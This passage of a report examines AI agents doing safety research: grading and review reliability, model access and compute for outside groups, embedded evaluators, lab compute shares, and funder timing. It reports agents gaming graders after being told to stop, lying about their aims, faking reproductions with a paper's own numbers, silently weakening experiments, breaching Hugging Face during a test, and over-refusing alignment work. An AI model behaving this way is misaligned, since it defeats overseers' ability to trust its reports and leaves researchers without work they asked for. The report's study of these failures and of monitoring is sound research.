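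The third project, collecting evidence for a blog post on how Claude's opinions influence AI safety researchers, had no natural score, so language models graded each draft. After about 150 submissions the post had hardly changed. The agents were exploiting the grading, and they continued after the researchers told them to try something else. The researchers later repeated the project and dismissed the second attempt entirely. That was too harsh, because some agents had done some real work, such as collecting and analysing data from a research forum.

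The researchers thus overrated one run and underrated another. Their best tool was to copy an agent's conversation partway through and ask the copy what it was trying to do. The answers were often frank, but an agent could lie. Three projects at one organisation are a small sample. The team also says its one-sided assignment for the blog post may have encouraged the gaming.

When the team repeated the second and third projects, the new agents chose similar strategies and failed in similar ways. The agents in both attempts at the blog post even found the same unusual main piece of evidence, which nobody had suggested. A funder who pays for a second run to confirm the first may therefore learn little if the two agree.

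### How often agents game the score

In Anthropic's August study, Chen and colleagues had a monitor scan the full record of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' written reasoning, and had Claude Opus 4.8 examine each suspicious record in full. They confirmed gaming in 39 attempts, or 2.4 percent. Only one of these reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a method that the study reports.

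At that rate, a person who reads 20 attempts at random has about a 61 percent chance of seeing no gaming. Reading the top-scoring attempts is a better use of the time, because successful gaming moves an attempt up the leaderboard. But those attempts don't reliably show how the agents behave in general, which a group needs to know before it gives them harder work.

The 2.4 percent covers only the gaming that the monitor flagged and Claude confirmed. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. The rate also depends on the task. Chen and colleagues' agents had to satisfy several benchmarks, and an automated reviewer read their code first. In the first attempt at Arcadia's blog post, where the score was based on language models' opinions, all the agents ended up gaming it.

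### Cheaper checks

Tests that the agents never see take the least reviewer time per result, because once people have built one, a program can apply it to every method. But a hidden test becomes less reliable with use. In the August study, Chen and colleagues used theirs to choose which leading method to examine further, so it was no longer an independent check on that method, and they needed a separate audit. Arcadia's agents received their score on a hidden test after every submission, and some began to optimise for that score directly. Hidden tests also cannot cover questions that nobody knows how to score.

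The August agents wrote short papers that let a person understand a method without rerunning it. The system locked each text before any result came in, so the agents could not adjust their explanation to fit the outcome. Locking the text does not correct for picking the best of 150 noisy scores, though. Someone also has to read the papers, and at ten minutes each, 1,601 papers would take about 267 hours, more than two months of checking for the group in the example above.

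Automated code review removes some of that work. In the August study, one monitor checked the code for rule violations and another compared it with the short paper. The scoring program accepted only code that had passed. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that in other studies, automated reviewers with access to the logs caught nearly all planted cases in which an experiment had not been run. The reviewers caught fewer mismatches between a paper and its code, and they missed problems of interpretation in student projects. In the August study, the reviewing monitor ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the research agents, so it may well have missed the same errors they did.

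A checking program can also be wrong. The Purdue agents at first reported verified results for 269 of 289 standard optimisation problems. Another agent found that the checking program had accepted steps it should have rejected, and only 188 results passed a recheck. A later run raised the number to 203. Agents found and repaired this error before any person had looked, which supports automated review. Even a flawless checking program only confirms that a proof or calculation is correct, and a person or another agent still has to decide whether it answers the right question.

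AI reviewers also judged whole papers in the shadow evaluations, and they reliably rejected the agents' weak ones. Kirgis and colleagues suggest from this that agents may be better at judging research than at doing it, in which case their reviews could serve as a training signal. But all the papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. A group that wants to find the ten sound results among twenty also needs a reviewer that recognises good work.

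Replication by a different model is unreliable for now, although it sounds like the strongest of these checks. *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agent set-ups on 93 tasks from published research in 12 areas. The best set-up fully reproduced 14 percent of them, and validation was the agents' weakest stage. So when an agent fails to reproduce a result, the agent is more likely to be at fault than the result. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) reports that repeated audits of the same paper can reach different conclusions, and that agents sometimes returned the paper's own numbers when they lacked the materials to reproduce them. In one case, the organisers of an audit withdrew a claim that a result was wrong because the replication had compared running times in different units.

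In experiments by Hossain and colleagues, leading models from different companies had about as many errors in common as models from the same company, so checking results with another company's leading model adds little independence. Six leading models were worth 1.9 independent judges, and adding five small open models raised that to 3.8. But the small models were less accurate, and a vote among all eleven was right slightly less often than a vote among the best three. A replication that uses a different method may be a better source of independence, because it can fail for different reasons.

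Such checks still go better when people lead them, at least in one randomised study that *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites. In that study, 103 teams assessed whether published research was reproducible. Teams without AI scored 94 percent, teams that used AI as an assistant scored 91 percent, and teams led by AI scored about 37 percent.

Few groups know how good their reviewers are. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* describes a proposal to give safety researchers AI-generated work with planted flaws, without warning them, and count how many flaws they find. Researchers who miss simple flaws will probably miss subtle ones too. The author now thinks the original design mostly does not work, though a similar one might. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a version in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and a second team looks for them using other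 agents. A group could use this exercise to learn which flaws its reviewers miss before it pays for another few hundred results.

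## What outside groups can buy and what only the laboratories have

An outside group that wants to do safety research with agents needs a strong model to run them and enough usage to keep them busy. It also needs a version that doesn't refuse the work, because safety researchers often have to produce deceptive or dangerous behaviour to study it. Some projects require the weights and internals of the model under study, so that researchers can read its computations or retrain it. Others require training at production scale, with the data, chips and methods a laboratory uses on the models it sells. Any customer can buy access to a strong model and as much usage as their budget allows. The other three kinds of access depend mostly on what a company is willing to publish or share.

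### The strongest models on sale

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new models within ten days in November 2026. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra both cost $8 per million tokens the agent reads (input) and $40 per million tokens it writes (output). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol costs a quarter as much, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon costs half as much from December.

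At these prices, the cost of an hour of research depends a lot on the software around the model. Suppose an agent writes 50,000 tokens an hour and reads 5 million, mostly by rereading the record of its own work at every step. Anthropic charges only $0.20 per million tokens for text that Fable 5.2 has recently processed and stored. If 95 percent of the reading qualifies for that rate, the agent costs about $5 an hour, close to the $4 that Chen and colleagues estimated for theirs. If none of it qualifies, the same hour costs $42. Fable 5.2 is also half price for batches of requests that can wait, which suits a group grading thousands of transcripts overnight.

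The best model on sale may be weaker than the best one a laboratory uses internally, and customers can't tell by how much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot risk assessment for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. OpenAI has also agreed to let Apollo Research examine some unreleased models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

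Several companies also restricted access to new models in 2026, either before selling them to everyone or instead of doing so. Google first gave Gemini 4 Argon to its Fairwind Program, a group of governments and trusted partners that need its strongest cybersecurity models, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app*. Paying developers got it about two weeks later, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations in September and planned to offer it to paying customers within days.

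Claude Mythos 5.2 is still restricted, but it is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, with weaker cybersecurity and biology safeguards. An outside group that uses Fable therefore has an equally capable model, though the safeguards block some uses. These delays and restrictions have hindered most safety researchers little so far. But they show that a company can hold back a model whenever it thinks the model is dangerous, and it might think that of a model that is much better at research.

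### How much usage a grant buys

Anthropic has run roughly 30,000 agents at once on a single internal platform. If each cost $4 an hour, an outside customer would pay $120,000 an hour for the same number, and a million dollars would last a little over eight hours. This comparison overstates the difference in useful work, because agents inside the company spend much of their time waiting for people and many do work unrelated to safety.

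A fairer comparison starts from the inference that OpenAI's median researcher was using, about $600 a day. Ten outside researchers using that much for 250 days a year would need $1.5 million a year, half of what their time would cost at the $150 an hour Anthropic paid in its study. A large foundation could pay for this much inference for several teams, but the laboratories' free credits are far too small to cover it.

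OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* lists grants of up to $1,000. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) describes a similar scheme for safety and alignment researchers, and in July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) put that scheme's usual grant at $1,000. The median researcher at OpenAI would use up $1,000 in less than two days. The same amount would pay for the agents, but not the chips, for one of Chen and colleagues' ten searches.

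Fellowships provide more. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* gives the terms of OpenAI's pilot fellowship, which runs from September 2026 to February 2027. The figures for Anthropic's fellowship come from *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*, an unofficial copy of the programme's page.

| Scheme | What researchers get | Conditions and limits |
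|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Up to $1,000 in credits, valid for 12 months | An affiliation with a university, research organisation or nonprofit; public models only |
| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | Usually $1,000 in credits, sometimes more | A topic that Anthropic considers high priority; standard usage policies apply |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Stipend, compute support, credits and mentoring | A finished paper, benchmark or dataset; no access to internal systems |
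| Anthropic Fellows Program | $3,850 a week, about $15,000 a month for compute, and mentoring | Four months, for candidates with strong technical skills |

OpenAI does not give credits to people without an institution, and it encourages applications only from countries where it sells its models. It says it is especially interested in researchers with little money or institutional support, for whom $1,000 may be enough to try an idea.

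An Anthropic fellow costs about $67,000 in stipend over four months and $60,000 in compute. Anthropic therefore already spends almost as much on compute as on the person, a much higher share than in Cotra's grants, though these figures leave out mentors' time. The $60,000 would pay for 29 searches like those Chen and colleagues ran on small models, but not for the chips in one of their week-long runs on a larger model.

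### A model that will do the work

Staff at the UK AI Security Institute have found that Claude refuses alignment research requests too readily, according to Africa. A researcher can rephrase a refused request, but an agent working overnight may lose hours or replace the blocked experiment with a milder one without saying so, leaving a reviewer to notice the change.

Newer models may block less safety research. Anthropic claims that Fable 5.2 blocks about 55 percent fewer legitimate requests than Fable 5.1, but this is the company's own figure and covers requests in general. It may not apply to researchers who build deceptive models or write jailbreaks, because their requests are unusual.

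Organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2 at the same price as Fable, but only for beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports. A biosecurity group might qualify, but a group that studies scheming doesn't clearly fit either programme, and the safeguards that Mythos relaxes may not be the ones that hinder its research. Free credits don't remove these obstacles, because the usual policies still apply. Anthropic explicitly says that recipients in its parallel scheme for scientists get no exemption from those policies and no access to non-public models.

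Laboratories can switch off safeguards for their own staff. Most outside groups can come closest to this by retraining an open-weight model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, but they then have to run the model themselves and accept a weaker agent.

### Weights, internals and production training

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has full access to its internals and pays only for the chips to run it. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that DeepSeek, Meta and the Chinese company Zhipu had published the weights of their frontier models, while Google and xAI had published only the weights of weaker models. OpenAI let customers fine-tune a model through its API with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts, but did not give them access to the weights. TecAdmin lists eight models released in November 2026, including one from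 Alibaba, and customers can't download any of them.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. In Africa's moderate scenario, the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every 129 days. If open models follow the same curve four months behind, they can handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models can. This conversion is rough because the lag may differ between measures of ability.

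For many experiments even that lag doesn't matter, because the agent can run on a different model from the one it studies. Chen and colleagues' agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which was then on public sale, and studied small open models. An outside group with about $20,600 could have paid for the agents and chips in all ten searches, and it can now repeat them with Anthropic's published code.

An outside group couldn't have repeated the trials on commercial models, because those trials needed Anthropic's production training system or an early version of Claude that no laboratory sells. Outside groups can rent chips and train open models of moderate size, but they can't buy the models, data and training systems needed to test whether a method works in production.

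### Outsiders inside the laboratories

A few outside groups now get some of this access as embedded evaluators, who work inside a laboratory and report on its safety. Anthropic started giving METR employee-like access in October 2026. Six METR staff have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public.

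Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of the company's risk reports.

OpenAI announced its own first phase in November, with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to subvert the measures meant to align or control them. Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests for six weeks (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Goodfire's researchers will study the internals of models during training.

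Depending on their task, the assessors can see source code, training data and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training. OpenAI also promised Apollo the compute for independent tests, according to terms quoted in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

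Critics say this falls well short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff it hasn't approved in advance. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves the members of the assessing teams.

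Even with full employee-like access, these groups would mostly check a laboratory's claims about its own models. An outside researcher with a new training method seems to have no comparable way to try it on a production model.

The laboratories choose whom to admit to these programmes, so a larger token budget would not get a group in. They look for expertise and, in Anthropic's case, independence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially. Someone else therefore has to pay their salaries, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding them. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting company, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. A philanthropic funder who wants more of this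 work done by groups without commercial ties can expect to pay mainly for people, since the laboratory already has the models and the chips.

### How outside groups use agents themselves

In March 2026, Africa reported that LASR Labs and FAR.AI, two outside safety research organisations, had early-stage schemes to automate their projects. Arcadia Impact had gone further by August. Each of its runs took at most 96 agent-hours, or less than $400 in inference at $4 an hour. At that price, difficulty in reading the logs probably held Arcadia back more than the cost of the agents. Most such groups do not seem to publish what they spend on compute, so it is hard to say how many are short of it.

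The investigation of the July incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had too few people for the amount of material. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, had six days at OpenAI to examine the records. Mother Jones quotes their report as saying that they "had to heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment and reliability were much worse than those of human researchers. Greenblatt added that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, or missed key details. The agents made it possible to cover the material in time, but using more of them would not have fixed these faults.

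Some advocates of automated safety research think outside groups can catch up through better agent software. They argue that researchers lack the infrastructure to make use of current models, that building it could take more than two years, and that good software might make today's model as useful as the next one. Compute could come from foundations, governments or donations by cloud companies. Others reply that this work needs so much compute and such good access to frontier models that anyone who wants to do it should join a laboratory.

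The price example above gives the advocates some support, since good use of stored text cut the cost of the same work by almost 90%. But better software may not fix poor judgment. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their projects with different software and a different model, the resulting paper had many of the same faults. The laboratories are also building such software, and they can change the model as well, while an outside group can only change the software. At Anthropic, according to Africa, staff tell the teams that train the models what limits they run into, so the next model can improve on them.

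### Whether the laboratories will keep selling

Cotra uses the term "crunch time" for the period when AI sharply speeds up AI research and little time remains for safety work. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, she described two ways outside groups could lose access to the best AI systems during this period. A company far ahead of its competitors might keep its best system for itself and sell one just good enough to beat their products. Or it might sell the best system at a price few could afford, because chips used to serve customers can't be used to train the next model.

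She thinks that both are unlikely at the start of crunch time. The leading companies have no large protected advantage over one another, and she expects them to be within about a month of each other in ability. A company that refused to sell would lose revenue to its competitors and have to explain this to its investors. She is much less certain about what would follow, because faster progress makes a small lead more valuable, and secrecy becomes more tempting as competitors fall behind. A one-month lead makes a company about 6 percent more capable than its nearest competitor if ability doubles every year, but twice as capable if ability doubles every month.

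Events in 2026 fit her expectation for the early period. In November, Anthropic cut the price of its top model by a fifth, to 20 percent below that of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (Forlini, 2026). Eight days later, OpenAI matched Anthropic's price with GPT-6.2 Astra. Google charged less than both.

But renting chips became more expensive over the same year. So AI labor is getting cheaper for outside groups, while the experiments that AI agents set up may cost more. Owning chips would protect a funder against rising rents, but the funder would still need a deal with a laboratory to run its newest model on them.

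Low prices are weaker evidence about secrecy. A company can sell one model cheaply and keep a better one, and the pilots with METR and Apollo confirm that laboratories do have unreleased models. The delay between a model's first internal use and its public sale would be a better early warning. For Argon, the public knows that two weeks passed between the restricted and general releases, but not how long Google had been using the model before that. If embedded evaluators could publish the dates of first internal use, funders would know whether the delay was growing.

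### Where the gap matters most

Outside groups can red-team and evaluate models already on sale almost as well as the laboratories can, as long as safeguards don't block their requests. They can also test monitors on recorded actions using public or open models. Monitoring a frontier model's reasoning is harder because the companies don't normally show customers all of the model's raw chain of thought, its unedited written reasoning. METR did receive raw chains of thought in its pilot. Better access to models would do little for conceptual research, which is short of people who can judge the arguments.

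An interpretability group can develop and test its methods on open models, and a lag of four months is usually acceptable. But once the group has a method, somebody with access to the weights has to test whether it also works on the newest Claude or GPT model.

The gap between outside groups and laboratories is largest for new training methods and for research on how models behave inside the companies that build them. An outside group can cheaply search for a method on a small open model, but only a laboratory can test whether it works in production, and it must divert chips and staff time from other work to run the test. A group studying whether agents sabotage a laboratory's own research needs the laboratory's records of what those agents did. Apollo is about to examine such records at OpenAI, with six people working for four months.

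## Whether laboratories will give safety work the chips

Safety teams inside a frontier laboratory don't have the access problems of outside groups, but they compete for chips with paying customers, who use them to run finished models, and with capability researchers, who use them to build better ones. If agents make research labor cheap, safety and capability researchers will both want more chips for experiments, so competition would be most intense when safety teams could do the most with extra compute.

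Anthropic's accounts, published in October 2026 ahead of its stock-market listing, show how strong both competitors are. The company earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026). *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, by the economist Gan (2026), reports from the same filing that serving paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of the compute spending. Each dollar spent on compute to serve them therefore brought in at least $6.70 on average.

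Even so, at least 73 percent of the spending went to research, model development, internal use and free users. Anthropic says that demand for compute has historically exceeded what it had. Gan infers that the company values extra research compute more than the revenue that compute would earn from customers. If so, a safety team may find it even harder to take chips from capability research than from customers. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi reads the filing as making automated AI research the core of the business plan and as claiming that Anthropic would otherwise lose to its rivals. Anthropic also warns investors in the filing that AI-assisted research could advance capabilities faster than the company can develop safety measures, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic’s IPO Reality Check* (2026).

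### What the laboratories have promised and disclosed

In the best-known promise, OpenAI pledged in 2023 to give its Superalignment team a fifth of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The pledge did not cover compute OpenAI bought later. If a company's compute doubles every year, a fifth of its 2023 stock is only 1.25 percent of its stock in 2027. Jan Leike resigned in May 2024, saying the team had sometimes struggled to get compute, and OpenAI disbanded the team the same month.

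Anthropic has since disclosed a figure for safety's share of its AI research compute, but has not committed to one. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that laboratories publish how they allocate compute, and reported that about 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week went to safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) dates that week to 13–20 July. Anthropic called the figure conservative because, when compute served safety and capability equally, it counted that compute as capability work.

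Press reports disagree about what a second figure, 12 percent, measures. The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI* gives it as safety's share of the compute for research that AI carries out. If that is right, safety's share of compute is twice as large in research by Anthropic's agents as in its research overall. EconoTimes describes the 12 percent as the share of research compute that went to AI-driven work of every kind, which would not measure safety work. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives a range of 6 to 12 percent and calls the work "safety monitoring", which is narrower than safety research.

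If the July week was typical, and if all compute not serving paying customers counted as research, safety's 6 percent share came to about $390 million of compute in the first half of 2026. The true figure may be lower, because some of that compute served free users. On the same assumptions, raising the share to 20 percent would have taken about $900 million more from other work over those six months. In a 2024 proposal that Gan cites, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

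A share measured in one week is weak evidence of what a company will do under pressure. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra said that the leading companies had not given figures for how much of their AI or human labor would go to safety during crunch time. They would then be under heavy pressure to stay ahead of competitors. She imagined a company with the equivalent of 100,000 very capable human workers that assigns only 100 of them to safety. That might still be more labor than its safety team had before, but capability research would be moving far faster than it does now.

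Cotra considers this the most likely way for the companies' safety plans to fail, more likely than alignment proving extremely hard. Large companies find abrupt changes difficult, so she would like safety's share of internal inference to rise steadily as the models improve. Anthropic's 6 percent is well above her 0.1 percent, but it is a share of all research compute and dates from before the period she is worried about. Gan notes that the voluntary accord six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026 did not set aside any compute for safety research.

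### Which research speeds up first

Even with a constant share of the chips, safety research would fall behind capability research if agents were better at capability research. One forecast is that most areas of capability research will speed up tenfold before most areas of safety research do. A tenfold speed-up means making ten years of progress, at today's pace, in one year.

The forecaster scored five areas of safety research and five of capability research from 1 to 10 on seven factors, combining personal judgment with ratings from three chatbots. A higher score means agents can speed up the work more easily. After weighting, the safety areas averaged 5.21 and the capability areas 6.45. Agent software and more efficient training scored highest, at 7.35 and 7.09, and alignment theory scored lowest, at 4.04. Among the safety areas, dangerous-capability evaluations and control scored highest,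 at 5.93 and 5.78. Both scored above the search for better pre-training algorithms, which needs a lot of compute.

Capability research scored higher because its results are easier to measure and more of it is engineering. It also has more published papers and code for models to learn from, and companies have a stronger commercial reason to automate it. A scheming model would have more reason to sabotage safety research than capability research. Safety research's one large advantage in the scores was that it depends less on compute.

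Most of the gap comes from the quality of feedback. Without that factor, the weighted averages are 5.9 for safety and 6.0 for capability. This suggests that better tests for safety research could close most of the gap. But the forecaster spent only about a week on the exercise and warns that the conclusion depends on uncertain weights.

One critic objected that the forecast relied too much on scheming, since the first agents to match human researchers may not scheme. The forecaster answered that removing this factor would not change the result. The critic's stronger objection was that once models can do week-long tasks, capability researchers will need long tests that use a lot of compute to tell whether a new model is better, while many safety experiments will still take minutes or hours. The critic conceded that this would not slow work on efficiency, where ability stays constant, or on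 pre-training, which already has a good measure that takes little compute. Another reader pointed out that some safety work needs quantity more than quality. For example, a control researcher can use thousands of recorded attacks even if most are crude.

The forecaster accepted that last point but kept the same conclusion, and suggested that companies compensate by favoring safety research. They could promise it a share of their compute, or let safety teams use each new model for a month before capability researchers do.

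### Taking chips from customers or from capability research

In a working paper published in November 2026, Gan considers where the chips should come from if a regulator wants a laboratory to do more safety research. In the model, the laboratory starts with 50 percent of its compute in capability research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent serving customers. It needs 18 months at full speed to get from an AI system that automates coding to one that outperforms top experts. Its stock of compute doubles every six months. When it reaches that point, capability research stops, which frees its chips for other uses.

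In the model, some of the danger builds up with every month the laboratory spends at a given level of capability, and the rest comes with each increase in capability, however fast or slow. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces all later danger by the same proportion. The regulator tries to minimize the total danger, but can take only a limited amount of service from customers and can't delay any capability by more than 12 months.

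Taking chips for safety work from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. If the laboratory takes them from capability research instead, progress slows, and safety researchers have more time to learn before each new level of capability. The laboratory also spends longer at each level, and customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that become free at the end. In the main case, a unit of compute moved to safety from capability research removes 25 percent more danger than a unit moved from customers. The better source is the one that removes more danger for each unit of service that customers lose.

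With a small sacrifice by customers, 11.5 percent of their services over the 18 months, the answer depends on how many of the freed chips can serve them. If all of them can, customers' share rises to 95 percent at the end. Delay is then costly, and customers are the cheaper source. If none can, perhaps because hardware built for training suits customers badly, their share stays at 45 percent and capability research is cheaper. The answer changes when customers' final share is 63.5 percent. Other assumptions can override this:

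| Change to the main case | Cheaper source of extra safety compute |
|---|---|
| Customers give up more than about 30 percent of their services | Capability research, because each further unit costs customers more |
| Capability research starts with more than 64 percent of compute | Capability research, because losing one point delays it less |
| Safety research is a tenth as productive | Customers, because slower progress adds more danger than knowledge |
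| The value of extra service to customers falls more quickly | Capability research, if it falls quickly enough |

Anthropic seems to fit the second row, since its accounts for the first half of 2026 show that at least 73 percent of its compute spending did not serve paying customers. Gan concludes that extra safety compute there should come from slowing capability research. That conclusion is uncertain because the 73 percent includes free users and internal use, so capability research alone could fall below the 64 percent threshold. The comparable figure for 2025 was 62 percent, just under the threshold.

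Giving safety more compute early helps because knowledge gained at the start reduces all the danger that follows. Customers also lose less, since the early models are weaker and the laboratory has fewer chips to serve them with. Gan compares two plans that reduce services to customers by the same total value and take no compute from capability research. With a constant safety share of 14.8 percent of compute, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57.7 percent. If safety instead gets more than a third of compute at first and its share drops back to 5 percent by the halfway point in capability, the probability falls to 51 percent.

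These probabilities come from assumed scenarios and are not estimates of the chance of a real catastrophe. The 75 percent comes from an illustration by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed how the danger grows and how much safety research reduces it. With a starting probability of 25 percent, the early plan lowers it to about 14 percent. The choice between customers and capability research does not depend on the starting probability.

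The argument for spending early depends more heavily on its assumptions. In the main case, safety research is equally productive throughout, and researchers learn no more from 5 percent of a large stock of chips than from 5 percent of a small one. That is an odd assumption for anyone who thinks compute can replace researchers. When Gan lets safety research benefit from the growing stock, part of the advantage of spending early disappears. Spending later could become the better choice if safety research became considerably more than three times as productive over the 18 months, which better agents might well make possible. If those gains come late, as the forecast above predicts, chips given to safety teams at the start would achieve less than the model assumes.

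### Deciding what counts as safety research

A rule requiring laboratories to spend a share of their compute on safety research would be difficult to enforce, because safety and capability research may use the same code and chips. Gan cites work showing that chips are easy to detect and count, and that a cloud provider can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, but neither helps an inspector tell the two kinds of research apart. For example, Wen and colleagues had their agents work on training a strong model on a weak model's labels. A method that gets more out of poor labels could make future systems easier to supervise, and it could also make a product better at ordinary tasks.

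Such overlaps affect how well a fixed split of compute works. Gan tested fixed splits under 13 assumptions about safety research. In the ten where safety work does not advance capability, choosing a split without knowing which assumption is true adds at most 0.15 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe, given the small sacrifice by customers. Where safety work does advance capability, the same choice adds as much as 5.9 points.

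Cotra asked who would settle such cases if a law required half of a company's compute to go to safety. Auditors could ask every team leader what the team was doing, but she thinks this would take regulators with very deep technical knowledge, and that governments don't have them. Her interviewer suggested that companies could instead agree to use half their compute for safety, so that none fell behind. She expected this to raise serious antitrust problems, though a government might be able to coordinate it.

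The companies' own records don't yet settle whether safety work will get the chips. Anthropic says in its filing that it plans and assesses its compute as one pool, not by workload, and its estimate of 6 percent relied on labels that staff applied as best they could for one week. A company that had to meet a quota would have a reason to apply the safety label loosely. It could also meet the quota with work of little value, by running thousands of agents on safety questions without anyone reading the answers.

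Anthropic plans to let its embedded evaluators monitor measures like these, which would let outsiders check the labels. The suggested one-month head start for safety teams would be easier to verify than a share of compute, because an evaluator could compare the dates when each team first used a new model. Somebody would still have to decide which teams count as safety teams, but only once per team instead of once per experiment.

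## When funders should spend on AI labor

Funders have little say over how the laboratories divide their chips, but they can choose when to spend their own money. A foundation can pay people now, buy AI labor now, or invest and buy more and better AI labor later. Most large funders will do some of each, so they have to decide how much to invest for later.

### The money at stake

One person estimated in early 2026 that donors might eventually give almost $100 billion to AI safety at the company valuations of the time, mostly from shares in Anthropic. Someone else estimated about $40 billion, and the two had not discussed why they differed. AI safety nonprofits were spending about $1 billion a year.

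Even $40 billion is far more than those nonprofits can use. The person behind the larger figure thinks a good investor can expect to more than double the money every year. If it only doubled, about $2 billion today would pay for eight years at $1 billion a year, because each year's budget would require setting aside only half as much today as the previous year's. By the same estimate, the projects still looking for funding were several times worse than the average funded one, and doubling yearly spending on the same organisations would roughly halve the value of an additional dollar.

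Funders could spend much larger sums on AI labor, especially during an intelligence explosion, when AI systems rapidly make AI itself more capable. At $4 an hour, $1 billion would keep 30,000 agents working for more than eleven months. That is about as many agents as Anthropic has run at once. But somebody has to give the agents worthwhile problems, and the estimate's author was not sure that anyone could spend even $10 billion effectively this way.

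Most of the new money isn't available yet. Anthropic's founders, staff and investors can't sell their shares freely, and the estimate was based on their having to wait until about six months after a stock-market listing. Anthropic didn't publish its accounts ahead of a listing until October 2026, so on that assumption the money will arrive in the spring of 2027 at the earliest. The estimate was that AI safety giving would reach about $2 billion a year by then. Some shareholders could give sooner by borrowing against their future donations.

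The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has pledged $25 billion but has not said over how many years. *AI #161 Part 2* criticises it for planning to spend in 2026 less than 1 percent of its wealth of over $100 billion, mostly on causes unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. Some safety groups couldn't accept its money, because they evaluate OpenAI's models and need to stay independent.

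### The case for waiting

In July 2026, two researchers at Forethought, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson, argued that large donors should save most of their money for the intelligence explosion. They presented the idea as early-stage research, in a podcast episode called Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*

First, they argue that if AI is about to transform the economy and the stock market has not priced this in, money invested well could plausibly grow 10 to 100 times. Second, they argue that organisations find it hard to grow today because they can't find enough good people. Once AI can fully substitute for human workers, a funder could expand a project by buying more AI labor instead of hiring. Third, they expect relative prices to shift when intellectual work becomes abundant. Large institutions would adapt slowly, leaving "crazy philanthropic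 bargains" for donors who move faster.

Funders would use AI researchers to speed up work on biodefence, information security and interpretability, along with neglected subjects that need no laboratory, such as population ethics. For those neglected subjects, a funder who no longer had to hire researchers might still have to hire experts to judge the arguments.

MacAskill thinks donors should keep giving in the meantime. He sees perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year in good opportunities now, and he thinks the best use of money today is often preparing to give more, and faster, later. Still, an unpublished draft of his reportedly suggests that a large donor might give only about 5 percent of its current budget before the end of 2029.

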